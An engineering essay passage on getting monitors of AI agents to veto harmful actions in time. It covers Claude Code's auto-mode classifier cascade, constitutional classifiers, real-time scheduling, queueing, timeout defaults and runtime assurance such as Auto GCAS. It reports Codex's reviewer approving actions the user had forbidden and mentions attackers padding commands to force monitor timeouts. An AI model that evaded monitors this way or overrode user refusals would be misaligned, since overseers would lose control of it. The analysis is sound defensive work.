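These rules came from the answer key and were complete, which a real user's instructions rarely are. The tasks were also chosen for their ambiguity, so a miss rate of 54% doesn't describe ordinary use. Claude Code's checker also varied between rounds, missing 13, 10 and 16 of the same 24 actions in three rounds with the original requests.

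The tasks come from *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026), the first independent test of auto mode. According to Yang and colleagues, that test also found that many state-changing actions never reached the classifier.

Once the rules were known, a checker's accuracy depended on whether it had access to the tools' output. A command to cancel a job may contain only the job's number, while the owner's name appears in the output of an earlier query. When Yang and colleagues ran a common test procedure with nine models, the checkers missed 60% of forbidden job cancellations without access to that output and 4% with it. Anthropic hides tool output from its classifier, which protects it from hostile instructions but also removes information it may need to recognize forbidden actions.

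Some of Codex's remaining misses had a different cause. When the rules were stated, its reviewer rated 30 actions as poorly authorised but only moderately risky, and approved 16 of them. In explaining 15 of those approvals, it mentioned that the action was reversible or limited in scale. That could be defensible where there is a long grace period, but the user had said no to these actions.

### A cascade for text

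Anthropic has reduced the compute used by a cascade furthest in its constitutional classifiers, which screen conversations for attempts to obtain dangerous information, such as information about chemical or biological weapons. The first version, described in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), increased the compute needed to run the model by 23.7% and raised the share of refused conversations by 0.38 percentage points.

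*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) replaced it with a cascade. In an early form, the first stage was a small language model that cost about a third as much as the second and passed about 10% of conversations to it. The average cost follows the same formula as the mean delay. If the second stage costs 1 unit per conversation it checks, the cascade costs 0.33 + 0.10 × 1 = 0.43 units per conversation. The first stage accounts for more than three quarters of that, so a cheaper second stage would have saved little.

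The final version uses a linear readout, like the one in the agent experiments, as its first stage. The readout uses almost no compute and passes on about 5.5% of conversations, which brings total compute to about 0.055, roughly an eighth of what the earlier cascade used. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports about 1% additional compute.

In a trial on a month of real traffic, the final system flagged 0.05% of queries for refusal. Anthropic compares this with 0.38% for the first version, but that figure comes from an earlier study with a different sample. When Cunningham and colleagues compared their systems directly, the older design refused 0.073% of queries and the early cascade refused 0.036%. The cascade used far less computation and changed the refusal rate only slightly.

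It also seems at least as hard to defeat. Testers found one serious weakness in about 198,000 attempts, compared with five in 569,000 for the early cascade. With so few cases, the difference could be due to chance.

This system averages the scores from its two stages with nearly equal weight, whereas in auto mode the second stage overrules the first. A highly suspicious score from the readout can therefore outweigh a mild one from the classifier. This works because the readout and the classifier tend to make different errors. On recorded attacks, their scores were less closely related than those of two ordinary classifiers, and the combination let fewer attacks through than either did alone.

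The 0.05% figure doesn't apply to Anthropic's newer models. For Claude Fable 5, Anthropic set the classifiers to block a wider range of borderline requests, which caused more false alarms. It reduced the harm from some of them by passing flagged biology questions to a less capable model, since a user who gets a slightly worse answer to a question about lab results loses less than one who gets no answer. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (August 2026) announced an update that cut switches to that model by about 85%.

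Timing is also less strict for text, because the classifiers check an answer while the model is still writing it and can stop it before the rest is written. An agent's command to delete a database usually can't be stopped partway through.

### Why suspicious actions take longest

Suppose the first stage takes 0.3 seconds, the second takes 10 seconds, and the first sends 8.5% of actions to the second. The times are invented, but 8.5% is auto mode's first-stage false alarm rate, which is close to *p* when nearly all actions are harmless. The mean delay is 0.3 + 0.085 × 10 = 1.15 seconds. Checking 200 actions adds less than 4 minutes to a task, compared with 33 minutes if every action went through the slow stage.

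The cascade vetoes an action only after both stages have flagged it, so every veto takes 10.3 seconds, not 1.15. If the action has a fixed window of 10 seconds, like the email in the first example, every veto comes too late.

If the windows are random and last 10 seconds on average, as before, an operator who puts the cascade's mean delay into the race formula would expect 11% of vetoes to be late. The correct figure is 64%, because a cascade saves time only on harmless actions, where lateness does no harm.

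The operator can fix this by letting the first stage hold a suspicious action while the second decides. Then only the first stage, which takes 0.3 seconds, has to finish before the action takes effect. The table compares four designs under these random windows, using auto mode's error rates on overeager actions.

| Design | Harmful actions that take effect | False alarm rate | Wait for harmless actions |
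|---|---|---|---|
| First stage vetoes by itself, in parallel with the action | 9% | 8.5% | None |
| Both stages run in parallel with the action | 70% | 0.4% | None |
| First stage runs in parallel and holds what it flags | 19% | 0.4% | Up to 10 s for 8.5% of them |
| Action waits for the whole cascade | 17% | 0.4% | 0.3 s for most, 10.3 s for 8.5% |

Adding a careful second stage without a hold makes the system far worse at preventing harm than the one-token check alone. With a hold, the operator gets nearly all the protection of a fully blocking cascade, and more than 90% of harmless actions don't wait. Claude Code goes further and holds every action it sends to the classifier until the classifier returns a verdict.

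Some tools don't let a monitor extend the window. Gmail's undo timer, for example, can't be extended once an email is sent. The first stage could instead undo the sending as soon as it flags the email, and the agent could send it again if the second stage finds nothing wrong. The user would see a short delay on a few emails, but this works only for actions that a program can cancel and repeat without side effects.

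## Can every veto be guaranteed to arrive on time?

A monitor that can't hold an action has to deliver its veto within a window that someone else sets, like Gmail's undo period. Ideally, the operator would know in advance that no veto will be late. Engineers make such guarantees for aircraft and factory controllers. They describe each job by its longest run time *C*, the shortest interval *T* between arrivals of the same kind of job, and a deadline. For a monitor, each job is the review of one action.

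Much of this theory goes back to Liu and Layland's 1973 paper, *Scheduling Algorithms for Multiprogramming in a Hard-Real-Time Environment*. A hard real-time system must finish every job within a fixed time, while a soft real-time system only needs an acceptable statistical distribution of response times.

### Which review should go first?

Suppose one processor runs three kinds of review, and each review must finish before the next one of its kind arrives.

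| Review of | Run time *C* | Shortest interval *T* | Share of the processor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shell commands | 1 s | 4 s | 25% |
| Web requests | 2 s | 6 s | 33% |
| Payments | 3 s | 13 s | 23% |

Together the reviews use up to 81% of the processor, their utilization.

With fixed-priority scheduling, the operator ranks the kinds of review once. The processor always works on the highest-ranked review waiting, interrupting a lower-ranked one if necessary. Liu and Layland proved that ranking the kinds from most to least frequent meets all the deadlines if any fixed ranking does.

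They also proved that *n* kinds of job will always meet their deadlines under this ranking if their utilization is no more than

*n × (2^(1/n) − 1)*

This is 100% for one kind of job, 83% for two and 78% for three, and it falls towards 69% as *n* grows.

Two jobs show why the limit is below 100%. The frequent job takes 4 seconds and arrives every 10, and the less frequent job takes 6 seconds and arrives every 14. If both arrive at second 0, the frequent job runs until second 4 and the less frequent job runs until second 10, just as the frequent job arrives again. If either took slightly longer, the less frequent job would still be unfinished at second 10. It would have to wait another 4 seconds and would miss its deadline at second 14, even though the two jobs use only about 83% of the processor's time.

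Earliest-deadline-first scheduling avoids this loss by always running the job whose deadline is nearest. Liu and Layland proved that it meets every deadline as long as utilization is at most 100%. In one of their examples, three jobs arrive every 3, 4 and 5 units of time respectively, and the first two take 1 unit each. The third can take only 1 unit with fixed priorities but 2.08 units with earliest-deadline-first. Linux has included such a scheduler since version 3.14, and an operator can use it to reserve processor time for a monitor.

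### Finding the worst response time

The three kinds of review use 81% of the processor, which is above the 78% bound. That doesn't mean that a deadline will be missed, because the bound is set by the most awkward combination of intervals. Audsley, Burns and colleagues (1993), in *Applying New Scheduling Theory to Static Priority Pre-emptive Scheduling*, describe an exact test. It assumes the worst moment for a review to arrive, which is together with every kind of review that ranks above it. The worst response time *r* is then

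*r = C + the sum of ⌈r/T_j⌉ × C_j over all higher-ranked kinds j*

The brackets mean rounding up, so ⌈r/T_j⌉ is the number of times a higher-ranked review can arrive before this one finishes. Since *r* appears on both sides, one starts with a guess and repeats the calculation until the answer stops changing. For the payment review, this goes as follows:

| Guess for *r* | Shell reviews | Web reviews | Payment review | Total |
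|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 s | 1 × 1 s | 1 × 2 s | 3 s | 6 s |
| 6 s | 2 × 1 s | 1 × 2 s | 3 s | 7 s |
| 7 s | 2 × 1 s | 2 × 2 s | 3 s | 9 s |
| 9 s | 3 × 1 s | 2 × 2 s | 3 s | 10 s |
| 10 s | 3 × 1 s | 2 × 2 s | 3 s | 10 s |

The payment review takes at most 10 seconds. By the same calculation, the shell command review takes at most 1 second and the web request review at most 3 seconds. The deadlines are 13 seconds for payments, 4 seconds for shell commands and 6 seconds for web requests, so no review will be late.

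Liu and Layland assumed that jobs arrive at regular intervals. Audsley and colleagues assumed only a minimum interval between jobs, and they also allowed deadlines shorter than that interval. Monitors need this second change because an action's cancellation window doesn't depend on how often the agent takes such actions. With short deadlines, utilization is a poor guide to whether reviews will finish on time. Suppose two kinds of action each occur at most once an hour, and each needs a 2-second review within a 3-second window. The reviews use about 0.1% of the processor's time, but if both actions occur at once, one review finishes after 4 seconds and is late.

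A delay before one review starts can also make another review late. In an example from Audsley and colleagues, an urgent job takes 3 units of time and arrives at most once every 12 units, while a less urgent job takes 6 units and has a deadline of 10. The less urgent job normally finishes within 9 units. But if the message that starts the urgent job can be up to 4 units late, a late start can be followed by a punctual one only 8 units later. The urgent job then runs twice before the less urgent job finishes at 12 units, missing its deadline.

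These response times cover only queueing and deciding. To guarantee that the veto arrives on time, the operator also needs an upper limit on how long it takes to notice the action, deliver the veto and halt the agent.

### Reviews that nothing can interrupt

Now suppose nothing can interrupt the payment review once it has started. If it starts just before a shell command and a web request arrive, both wait 3 seconds. The shell review then finishes at second 4, exactly on its deadline. Another shell command arrives at that moment and is reviewed first, so the web review runs from second 5 to second 7 and finishes one second after its deadline.

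Audsley and colleagues account for such waits by adding to the formula a blocking time *B*, the longest time a lower-ranked review can hold the processor without interruption. The utilization is still 81%, but web requests are no longer guaranteed to be reviewed on time. The payment review now finishes within 6 seconds instead of 10. If it can pause after each second of work, *B* falls to 1 second. The worst response times for shell commands and web requests are then 2 and 4 seconds, and every deadline is met again.

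A computer can interrupt a language model between two tokens, but must then either keep the unfinished work in memory or redo it later. According to *Queueing, Predictions, and Large Language Models*, the effect on performance depends on how the computer interrupts the model.

### Why language models break the assumptions

Liu and Layland said that the least defensible of their assumptions were perhaps regular arrivals and constant run times. Language-model monitors violate both.

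A model's run time depends mostly on how much it writes, which nobody knows until it has finished. Yang, Jiao and Xu (2024), in *A Queueing Theoretic Perspective on Low-Latency LLM Inference with Variable Token Length*, timed a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model on an A100 chip. The model took 2.9 seconds to write 128 tokens and 23.5 seconds to write 1,024. Input length mattered much less. For a 512-token output, increasing the input from 64 to 512 tokens raised the time only from 12.2 to 13.2 seconds.

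Batching makes the run time even less predictable. Yang, Jiao and Xu found that the time per token rises with the number of requests in the batch.

Arrivals are also irregular. In *Trusted Floors Under Untrusted Learners*, Tsai (2026) replayed a record of real requests to language models. The standard deviation of the gaps between requests was 2.94 times their mean, whereas purely random arrivals would give a ratio of 1. If an agent issues ten commands at once, there is no minimum interval between them. The operator can impose one by making the agent space out its actions, which delays the agent only during bursts.

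A remote service adds delays that the operator cannot see or limit. *SLA-Aware Distributed LLM Inference Across Device-RAN-Cloud* (2026) examines models that help robots navigate and must answer within 0.5 or 1 second. Under those limits, queue stalls and variation in network delays largely determine whether an answer can arrive in time.

Liu and Layland advised planning for irregular jobs by assuming the longest run time and the shortest interval, which can require much more capacity than the jobs normally use. Suppose a review usually takes 2 seconds but can take 60, and actions arrive at least 10 seconds apart. The reviews normally need 20% of one processor, but guaranteeing that every review finishes in time requires six processors that are idle nearly all the time, and at least a minute to review each action before it takes effect.

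Some developers use the slowest run they have measured instead. *Agentic Driving Coach* (2026), which describes a driving coach built on language models, ran each model 300 times and set its deadline at the slowest time. The deadlines were 186 ms for the smallest model and 613 ms for the largest. But if conditions stay the same, the next run has about a 1 in 301 chance of being slower than all 300. At 1,000 reviews a day, that is about three overruns on the first day.

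### Limiting how much the monitor writes

Review time depends mainly on output length, so an operator can limit it by capping the number of tokens. In *Queueing-Aware Optimization of Reasoning Tokens for Accuracy-Latency Trade-offs in LLM Servers*, Ozbas and Bastopcu (2026) measured 12 to 14 ms per reasoning token for an 8-billion-parameter model on an A100, plus a fixed overhead of up to 0.2 seconds. A review capped at 200 tokens would therefore take about 3 seconds. These are averages for one chip under particular conditions, so the operator should add a margin.

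A cap also shortens the wait for other reviews. In simulations by Yang, Jiao and Xu, lowering the cap from 3,000 tokens to 1,600 cut the average wait in the queue by 59%, to 23 seconds. The cap cut off nearly 30% of the answers in this simulation, though the researchers describe the requests that a cap affects as a small fraction. A chatbot's user might accept a shortened answer, but a monitor's output is useless if it is cut off before the verdict.

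Ozbas and Bastopcu calculated a separate optimal reasoning allowance for each of six kinds of question on one shared server, valuing a correct answer at 30 seconds of average delay. The results were about 340 tokens for school mathematics, 30 for science questions and none for competition mathematics. Reasoning does help with the competition problems, but too slowly to justify making every other request wait.

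The same calculation could lead a monitor to spend no time on its hardest cases. That would be a mistake if those cases included the most harmful actions, so an operator should weight each kind of action by the harm a wrong verdict would cause.

### Reserving capacity

A monitor can also miss deadlines because less important work is using its chip. Tsai tested a way to prevent this on a server where a learned program decides which requests to accept. A small guard program accepts a fixed number of important requests in each period, whatever the learned program proposes, and runs them first.

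Tsai deliberately made the learned program's predictions wrong. Without the guard, 86–94% of the important requests missed a deadline of about 1.8 seconds, while none of 2,880 missed it with the guard over 40 runs. The model's answers were only about 16 tokens long, similar to a short verdict from a monitor.

The guarantee depended on the order in which the server ran requests, as well as on which ones it accepted. In another test, the server accepted the same requests but ran them in order of arrival, and 71% of the important ones were late. The guarantee also failed when Tsai reserved more than the server could deliver. At 19% over capacity, 69% of the important requests missed their deadlines despite the guard.

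Bursts can exceed even reserved capacity. On the irregular real traffic, about a third of the important requests exceeded the reserved number and went unserved, compared with about 90% without the guard. A monitor would need either a larger reservation or a limit on how fast agents can act.

### A short review first, a longer one if time allows

*Algorithms for scheduling imprecise computations* (Liu, Lin and colleagues, 1991) describes another method, in which a system delivers an approximate result of acceptable quality when the exact one would be late. *Scheduling Periodic Jobs That Allow Imprecise Results* divides each job into a mandatory part, which produces the acceptable result, and an optional part, which improves it. The computer can stop the job at any time after the mandatory part, so only the mandatory parts must be guaranteed to finish on time.

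Suppose the payment review in the earlier example needs 8 seconds instead of 3. The three kinds of review would then need 120% of the processor's time, and no schedule could meet every deadline. But if the review produces a usable verdict in the first 3 seconds and the other 5 are optional, the earlier guarantee still holds. In the worst case, the mandatory part finishes at second 10. The processor is then free until second 12, so the optional part can run for 2 seconds before the deadline at second 13.

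This is a way to schedule an anytime algorithm. A language model that reasons before its verdict has no mandatory part, but the operator can create one by asking for the verdict first and the reasoning afterwards. In a cascade like Claude Code's, the first stage's single token could be the mandatory part, with guaranteed time to run, and the second stage would reason in whatever time remained.

### Serving language models by deadline

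Several recent systems schedule language models by deadline. Most are designed to keep a chatbot's text appearing smoothly, so they set deadlines for individual tokens instead of whole answers.

A long prompt can delay other requests on the chip while the model reads it, much like the payment review that nothing could interrupt. Servers therefore read long prompts in chunks. Small chunks add overhead, while large ones delay other users' tokens. In *Deadline-Aware Adaptive Prefill Chunking for Efficient Large Language Model Serving*, Song, Bai and colleagues (2026) choose the largest chunk that should finish before the next token is due. They prove that this meets every request's next-token deadline if the chip could meet those deadlines without reading any prompt and each chunk's run time is predicted accurately.

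The scheduler in *Optimal Scheduling Algorithms for LLM Inference* (Bari, Hegde and de Veciana, 2025) gives priority to requests that are close to missing a token deadline, which resembles earliest-deadline-first scheduling. Compared with an existing system, it cut the median wait for the first token by 53%. It also let the server handle 26% more requests while keeping that median below half a second. The wait for the first token matters most for a monitor that answers yes or no in one token, but the median doesn't show how long the slowest reviews take.

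Even a strict target for the time between tokens may not help a monitor that writes out its reasoning. *VelServe* (2026) aims to keep at least 99% of the gaps between a request's tokens to 150 ms or less. A 200-token verdict could meet that target and still take 30 seconds or more, because two of its gaps could exceed 150 ms.

*TimeBill* (Fan, Zou and Ma, 2025) sets a deadline for the whole answer. A small model first predicts how long the answer will be, with an average error of 43 tokens. The system multiplies this prediction by five for safety and estimates the run time. If the answer would take too long, the system speeds the model up by discarding part of its stored information about the prompt. With budgets of 5 to 10 seconds, this gave the best answers of the methods tested, and it finished about as many as a method that always discarded 95% of the information. Multiplying by more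 than five made the answers worse because the system discarded too much. If a monitor used this method, the discarded information might include the one fact that makes an action forbidden.

Fan and colleagues report that their estimate was a reliable upper limit on the actual run time in a test that capped answers at 64 tokens. But the shortest answer their system can predict is 16 tokens, and five times that is 80, which is already above the cap. The cap alone would have given the same limit, so this test can't show how reliable the length predictions are.

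A model can also keep track of its own time. *Timely Machine* (2026) cut models' time budgets by a quarter and found that some, including Qwen3-8B, could not adapt and failed to finish. The researchers had also trained a model of similar size to check the remaining time, and it finished more of its tasks.

Sharing work between reviews makes scheduling harder. Reviews often begin with the same instructions, so a server can save time by processing those only once. *LLM Query Scheduling with Prefix Reuse and Latency Constraints* proves that scheduling such requests to meet first-token deadlines is NP-hard, so no known efficient method works in every case. Liu and Layland's rule of running the nearest deadline first no longer guarantees the best result.

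### When there is no worst case

Without a longest run time or a shortest interval, an operator can still calculate how often vetoes will be late. The simplest queueing model, which *Vesta* (2026) applies to language-model servers, has one server and requests that arrive at random. Run times follow an exponential distribution, like the random windows in the earlier examples. If requests arrive at an average rate of λ per second, and the server can complete μ per second, then with reviews in order of arrival

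*P(delay exceeds t) = e^(−(μ − λ)t)*

The delay includes both the wait and the review. If reviews take 2 seconds on average, μ is 0.5 per second. At half load, λ is 0.25, and the chance of exceeding a 10-second window is e^(−2.5), or 8%. At 80% load, the chance rises to e^(−1), or 37%.

The last column of the table gives the result for the same random arrivals when every review takes exactly 2 seconds.

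| Load | Average delay, varying reviews | Late after 10 s, varying reviews | Late after 10 s, constant reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 2.5 s | 2% | almost none |
| 50% | 4 s | 8% | 0.4% |
| 80% | 10 s | 37% | 15% |
| 90% | 20 s | 61% | 41% |

The three kinds of review in the earlier example used 81% of their processor and were never late. At nearly the same load, random arrivals and varying run times make more than a third of vetoes late. A monitor that has to be on time therefore needs a lot of spare capacity. With run times that vary around an average of 2 seconds, keeping late vetoes to 1% would require a load of no more than about 8%. A faster monitor shortens both the review itself and the wait in the queue. If reviews arrive at the rate that gives the 2-second monitor a 50% load, cutting the average review to 1.4 seconds reduces late vetoes from 8% to 1%.

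Making review times more even also helps, as the last column shows. For any distribution of review times *S*, the average wait in the queue is

*λ × E[S²] / (2 × (1 − load))*

where E[S²] is the average of the squared review times. Squaring gives a few long reviews a large influence on everyone's wait.

Queueing can change which monitor is better. Under random 10-second windows and with no queue, the uneven monitor from the race example (1 second in 90% of cases, 11 seconds in the rest) was late 15% of the time and the steady 2-second one 18%. But at half load, the average wait is 3.25 seconds for the uneven monitor and 1 second for the steady one, because each 11-second review holds up the reviews behind it. Including this wait, the uneven monitor is late 32% of the time and the steady one 25%.

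*Flow-Controlled Scheduling for LLM Inference with Provable Stability Guarantees* (2026) proves that, whatever the scheduling method, delays grow without limit when the expected work exceeds the memory a chip has for requests in progress. An operator therefore has to track memory as well as processor time, especially if the monitor must read long agent histories.

These formulas assume that requests arrive independently, but an agent's actions often don't. An agent that goes wrong may issue many commands quickly, so the queue can be longest when a veto matters most.

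### Which promise can an operator make?

A hard guarantee is realistic for simple rules, such as one that blocks any command to delete a production database. Some text-matching methods become extremely slow on long inputs, so the operator has to limit input length. The linear readout from the earlier experiments is another candidate because it does the same amount of arithmetic for every action. In either case, the guarantee requires reserved processor time and a minimum interval between actions. Running the check on the same machine as the tool avoids a network delay that nobody can limit.

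A language model with capped output on reserved hardware can almost guarantee an on-time veto. The cap limits how many tokens it writes, but the time per token is known only from measurement, so the operator can promise only a measured limit plus a safety margin. For a model that reasons without a cap or runs on someone else's servers, the operator can make only a statistical promise, such as 99% of vetoes arriving within 10 seconds.

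Tsai points out that a server can enforce a deadline for each request but not a percentile, because no single late request breaks a promise about 99% of them. A monitor that issued 10 of every 1,000 vetoes late would still meet that target, even if all ten were for commands that deleted databases. An operator can avoid this by checking the few irreversible commands with a rule that is guaranteed to finish in time and leaving the rest to the model, though the rule will stop only the commands that someone thought to include.

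## What should happen when the monitor is late?

Some verdicts will come late however much capacity an operator reserves, so the system needs a rule for what to do without a verdict. If the action proceeds while the monitor runs, it takes effect at the commit point unless the monitor has stopped it by then. If the action waits for a verdict, the operator can set a timeout and choose what the system does when it expires. The system can deny the action, allow it, keep waiting, hand the decision to a person or switch to a safer action, such as moving files to a recoverable folder instead of deleting them.

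### What each default costs

Let *p* be the probability that the action is harmful, *L* the loss if a harmful action goes through, and *c* the cost of refusing a harmless one. Allowing the action has an expected cost of *p* × *L*. Denying it costs (1 − *p*) × *c*, which is practically *c* when harm is rare. The system should therefore deny the action if

*p × L > c*

Suppose an action has a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing a $1,000,000 loss, and refusing it wastes $5 of the agent's time. Allowing the action costs $100 on average and denying it costs $5, so the system should deny it, even though it is almost always harmless. If the loss were only $1,000, allowing the action would cost 10 cents on average, and the system should allow it. The two choices cost the same when the loss is $50,000. A single default for every tool will therefore be wrong for some of them.

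The right value of *p* is the chance of harm given that the monitor was late, which can be well above the average. In Claude Code's auto mode, the first stage flagged 93.4% of overeager actions and 8.5% of harmless ones. If the second stage times out on a flagged action, the flag has already raised the chance of harm from 1 in 10,000 to about 11 in 10,000. Denying the action then costs less than allowing it for any loss above about $4,550. An attacker may also cause the timeout on purpose, for example by padding a command with so much text that the monitor can't finish reading it, and if the default is to allow, the command will then run.

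Waiting longer is worthwhile only while it costs less than the verdict could save. In the $1,000,000 case, the system could deny the action at a cost of $5, so even a perfect verdict would save at most $5. If an idle agent costs 1 cent per second, the limit is 500 seconds. In the $1,000 case, the system could allow the action at an expected cost of 10 cents, so the limit is 10 seconds.

Handing the decision to a person helps only if the person decides well. The testers in Anthropic's study refused 13.6% of dangerous commands. A reviewer with that refusal rate would leave about $86 of the $100 expected loss, far more than the $5 cost of automatic denial. Even a reviewer who cost nothing and never refused a harmless action would have to refuse more than 95% of harmful ones to beat automatic denial.

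A person can also be late, so the handover needs its own default. Claude Code sometimes asks for consent before it continues on a model that uses paid credits. In remotely controlled sessions, earlier versions waited 60 seconds for an answer and then continued on the default model. According to Anthropic, an unanswered prompt can now end the turn.

### What deployed systems do

Codex and Claude Code generally block the action when the reviewer gives no verdict. In Codex, an action that needs review runs only if the reviewer approves it. OpenAI says Codex reports timeouts separately from denials and tells the agent that a timeout alone doesn't prove the action unsafe. A denial comes with an instruction not to seek the same result by a workaround, so an agent that mistook a timeout for a denial might abandon a good plan.

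Claude Code's response depends on why its classifier gave no verdict:

| Cause | What Claude Code does |
|---|---|
| The classifier is overloaded, unreachable or too slow | Denies the action, and the agent usually tries again |
| A separate safety filter refuses the classifier's request | Denies the action and tells the agent to continue with other tasks |
| The conversation is too long for the classifier | Asks the user, or leaves the action undone if there is nobody to ask |

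Retrying may work after an overload, but the safety filter would refuse the same conversation again. During an outage, the agent can still do work that the classifier doesn't check.

The agent's retries also need a limit. When the check runs on Anthropic's servers, Claude Code sometimes pauses before the agent's next attempt, and it stops the turn after ten responses in a row without a verdict. Before version 2.1.280, it denied each action immediately and never stopped the turn, so an agent could have kept trying throughout an outage.

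Kubernetes, a widely used system for running programs across many machines, lets the operator decide what happens when a check is late. When someone asks to create or change something, Kubernetes can first send the request to a separate checking service, which *Dynamic Admission Control* calls an admission webhook. The operator sets how long to wait for an answer, between 1 and 30 seconds according to *Admission Controllers*, with 10 seconds as the default. The operator also sets a failure policy, which either rejects the request if the webhook doesn't answer ("Fail") or lets it through ("Ignore").

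Cisco explains that, by default, Kubernetes rejects a request if the webhook checking it fails or times out. KEDA, a tool that adjusts how many copies of a program Kubernetes runs, uses the "Ignore" setting instead, which lets requests through so that people can keep working when its checker is down. KEDA's *Admission Webhooks* tells operators to switch to "Fail" if they want every request checked.

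The "Ignore" setting works only if the webhook's timeout is short enough. SysEleven's *Implications of custom WebhookConfigurations* points out that programs sending requests to Kubernetes usually give up after 30 seconds. If the webhook's timeout is also 30 seconds, the sender may give up before Kubernetes can let the request through, in which case the request fails even though the operator chose to allow it.

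### The case for allowing by default

A broken webhook that rejects everything can take down programs that were running well. In a case Cisco describes, Kubernetes moves a program to another machine, where it can't start because the webhook is unavailable. The old copy is no longer running, so the denial causes an outage.

The general argument for allowing actions when the monitor fails is that a failure affects every action, while harmful actions are rare. Suppose a monitor is down for an hour in which agents propose 10,000 actions. If each denial costs $5, denying them all costs $50,000. If 1 in 10,000 actions is harmful and causes a $1,000 loss, allowing them all costs $1,000 on average. A denial can cost much more than $5 when customers are waiting for the service.

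This argument is sound for actions that can't do much damage, but the operator doesn't have to treat all 10,000 actions alike. If 100 of them could each cause a $1,000,000 loss, with the same 1 in 10,000 chance of harm, allowing those 100 would cost $10,000 on average. Denying them would cost $500, and the operator could still allow the other 9,900.

A faster monitor can also take over while the slow one is unavailable. If it has the error rates of auto mode's first stage (6.6% misses and 8.5% false alarms), the expected cost per action is 0.085 × $5 + 0.066 × *p* × *L*. The table compares this default with the others when the chance of harm is 1 in 10,000.

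| Possible loss | Allow | Deny | Use the fast check |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | $0.10 | $5 | $0.43 |
| $100,000 | $10 | $5 | $1.09 |
| $1,000,000 | $100 | $5 | $7.03 |

The fast check is the cheapest default for losses between about $4,550 and $690,000, but it has to keep working when the slow monitor fails. The two stages of auto mode use the same model, so an overload of that model would probably delay both.

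Even a strict operator has to exempt the actions that repair the monitor. If a webhook set to "Fail" crashes, Kubernetes may need to start a new copy, but the crashed webhook could block that copy from starting. A sample configuration in *Admission Controllers* avoids this by excluding the webhook's own programs and the core of Kubernetes from the check. SysEleven warns that some checkers offer a weaker exemption, which relies on the webhook itself to read a label. Kubernetes still has to contact the webhook about a labelled item, so this exemption doesn't work when the webhook is down.

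### Handing control to something simpler

Engineers who build aircraft and robots often can't deny actions by default, because a moving machine needs a command at every moment. In *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity*, Sha (2001) proposed a solution now known as the Simplex architecture. A complex controller normally runs the machine, and a simple, carefully verified one takes over when necessary. Crenshaw (2008) explains that this combination has the safety of the simple controller and the features of the complex one.

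The simple controller has to take over while it can still succeed. *Certified Control* (2021) calls the states from which it can always regain control the recovery region. Suppose a car is driving towards a wall at speed *v*, the wall is at distance *d*, and the brakes slow the car at a rate *a*. Stopping takes a distance of *v*²/(2*a*), so the time left before the car must brake is

*(d − v²/(2a)) / v*

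Suppose a car is 65 metres from a wall and its brakes slow it by 8 metres per second every second. At 20 metres per second, it needs 25 metres to stop, so it can travel for another 2 seconds before braking. At 30 metres per second, it needs 56 metres to stop, which leaves only 0.3 seconds. A monitor that needs 1 second would be in time at the lower speed but too late at the higher one, so the system has to recalculate the monitor's deadline as the car moves.

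*Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) describes the general method, called runtime assurance, in which a filter sits between the main controller and the machine. In one version, the filter calculates where the next command would take the machine and simulates the backup controller from there. If the backup could still reach a safe state, the filter lets the command through. Otherwise, the backup takes over. The filter makes this check before every step, so if the simulation is accurate, the machine never enters a state from which the backup can't bring it to safety.

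The main controller needs no verification and can be a neural network or a person. Even the backup can be unreliable. In *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*, Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021) check each of the backup's plans while the system runs, instead of verifying the backup in advance. They proved that this is safe and used it to prevent collisions in groups of F-16s controlled by neural networks that sometimes gave unsafe commands. Hobbs and colleagues explain that if the backup fails to find a new safe plan in time, such a system follows the last plan that passed the check. Because that plan is already available, a late answer does no harm.

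### A system that waits until the last moment

The US Air Force uses runtime assurance to stop pilots from flying undamaged aircraft into the ground. According to Edwards Air Force Base's *Keeping the warfighter safe*, the Air Force lost F-16s in 34 such accidents between 1992 and 2004, and 24 people died. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, or Auto GCAS, repeatedly predicts the path the aircraft would take if it rolled its wings level and pulled up at five times the force of gravity. It compares this path with a digital map of the terrain plus a safety margin. When the path meets the margin, Auto GCAS carries out the manoeuvre and returns control as soon as the aircraft will clear the ground.

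In May 2016, a student pilot passed out in a tight turn over Arizona, and his F-16 fell from over 17,000 feet to under 8,000 in less than ten seconds. An automatic voice warned him of his altitude. His instructor, watching from another aircraft, ordered him to recover as he fell past 12,500, 11,000 and 9,000 feet, but he was unconscious and could not respond. Auto GCAS took over at about the time of the third order and recovered the aircraft less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

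Auto GCAS waits this long because its designers ranked collision avoidance third among its requirements, after doing no harm and not interfering with the pilot. *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System design, integration, & flight test* likewise puts preventing nuisance activations above recovering the aircraft. One pilot said that a single unnecessary manoeuvre would probably make pilots switch the system off. The cost *c* of a false alarm then includes all the protection lost while the system is off.

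To find out when pilots would consider an automatic recovery a nuisance, researchers in 1995 had them dive towards the ground and start a recovery when they no longer felt comfortable. The researchers measured how much time was left at that point before a recovery would only just scrape the ground. From the results, they set a limit of 1.5 seconds. If less time than that is left, an alert pilot would already have pulled up, so an automatic recovery isn't a nuisance. Auto GCAS therefore has about 1.5 seconds in which it can act without annoying the pilot or hitting the ground.

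Auto GCAS does nothing if a subsystem it depends on has failed, because with faulty navigation data it might roll the aircraft upside down and pull it into the ground. It also stays inactive during landing and aerial refuelling, and pilots can reduce its safety margin for low flying or turn it off. Leaving the pilot in control when a subsystem fails is a sensible default because the pilot is usually conscious and flying well. Nobody is in that position when an AI agent works overnight, so the same default is harder to justify.

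In an undated count, Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* credits the system with saving 13 pilots and 12 F-16s since late 2014. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* gives a slightly lower count and says the system can prevent 98% of these accidents. The saves alone can't confirm that percentage because they exclude any crashes the system failed to prevent. The US Navy will also install the system on its Super Hornets and Growlers, according to Aviation Week (2026).

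### When stopping halfway does damage

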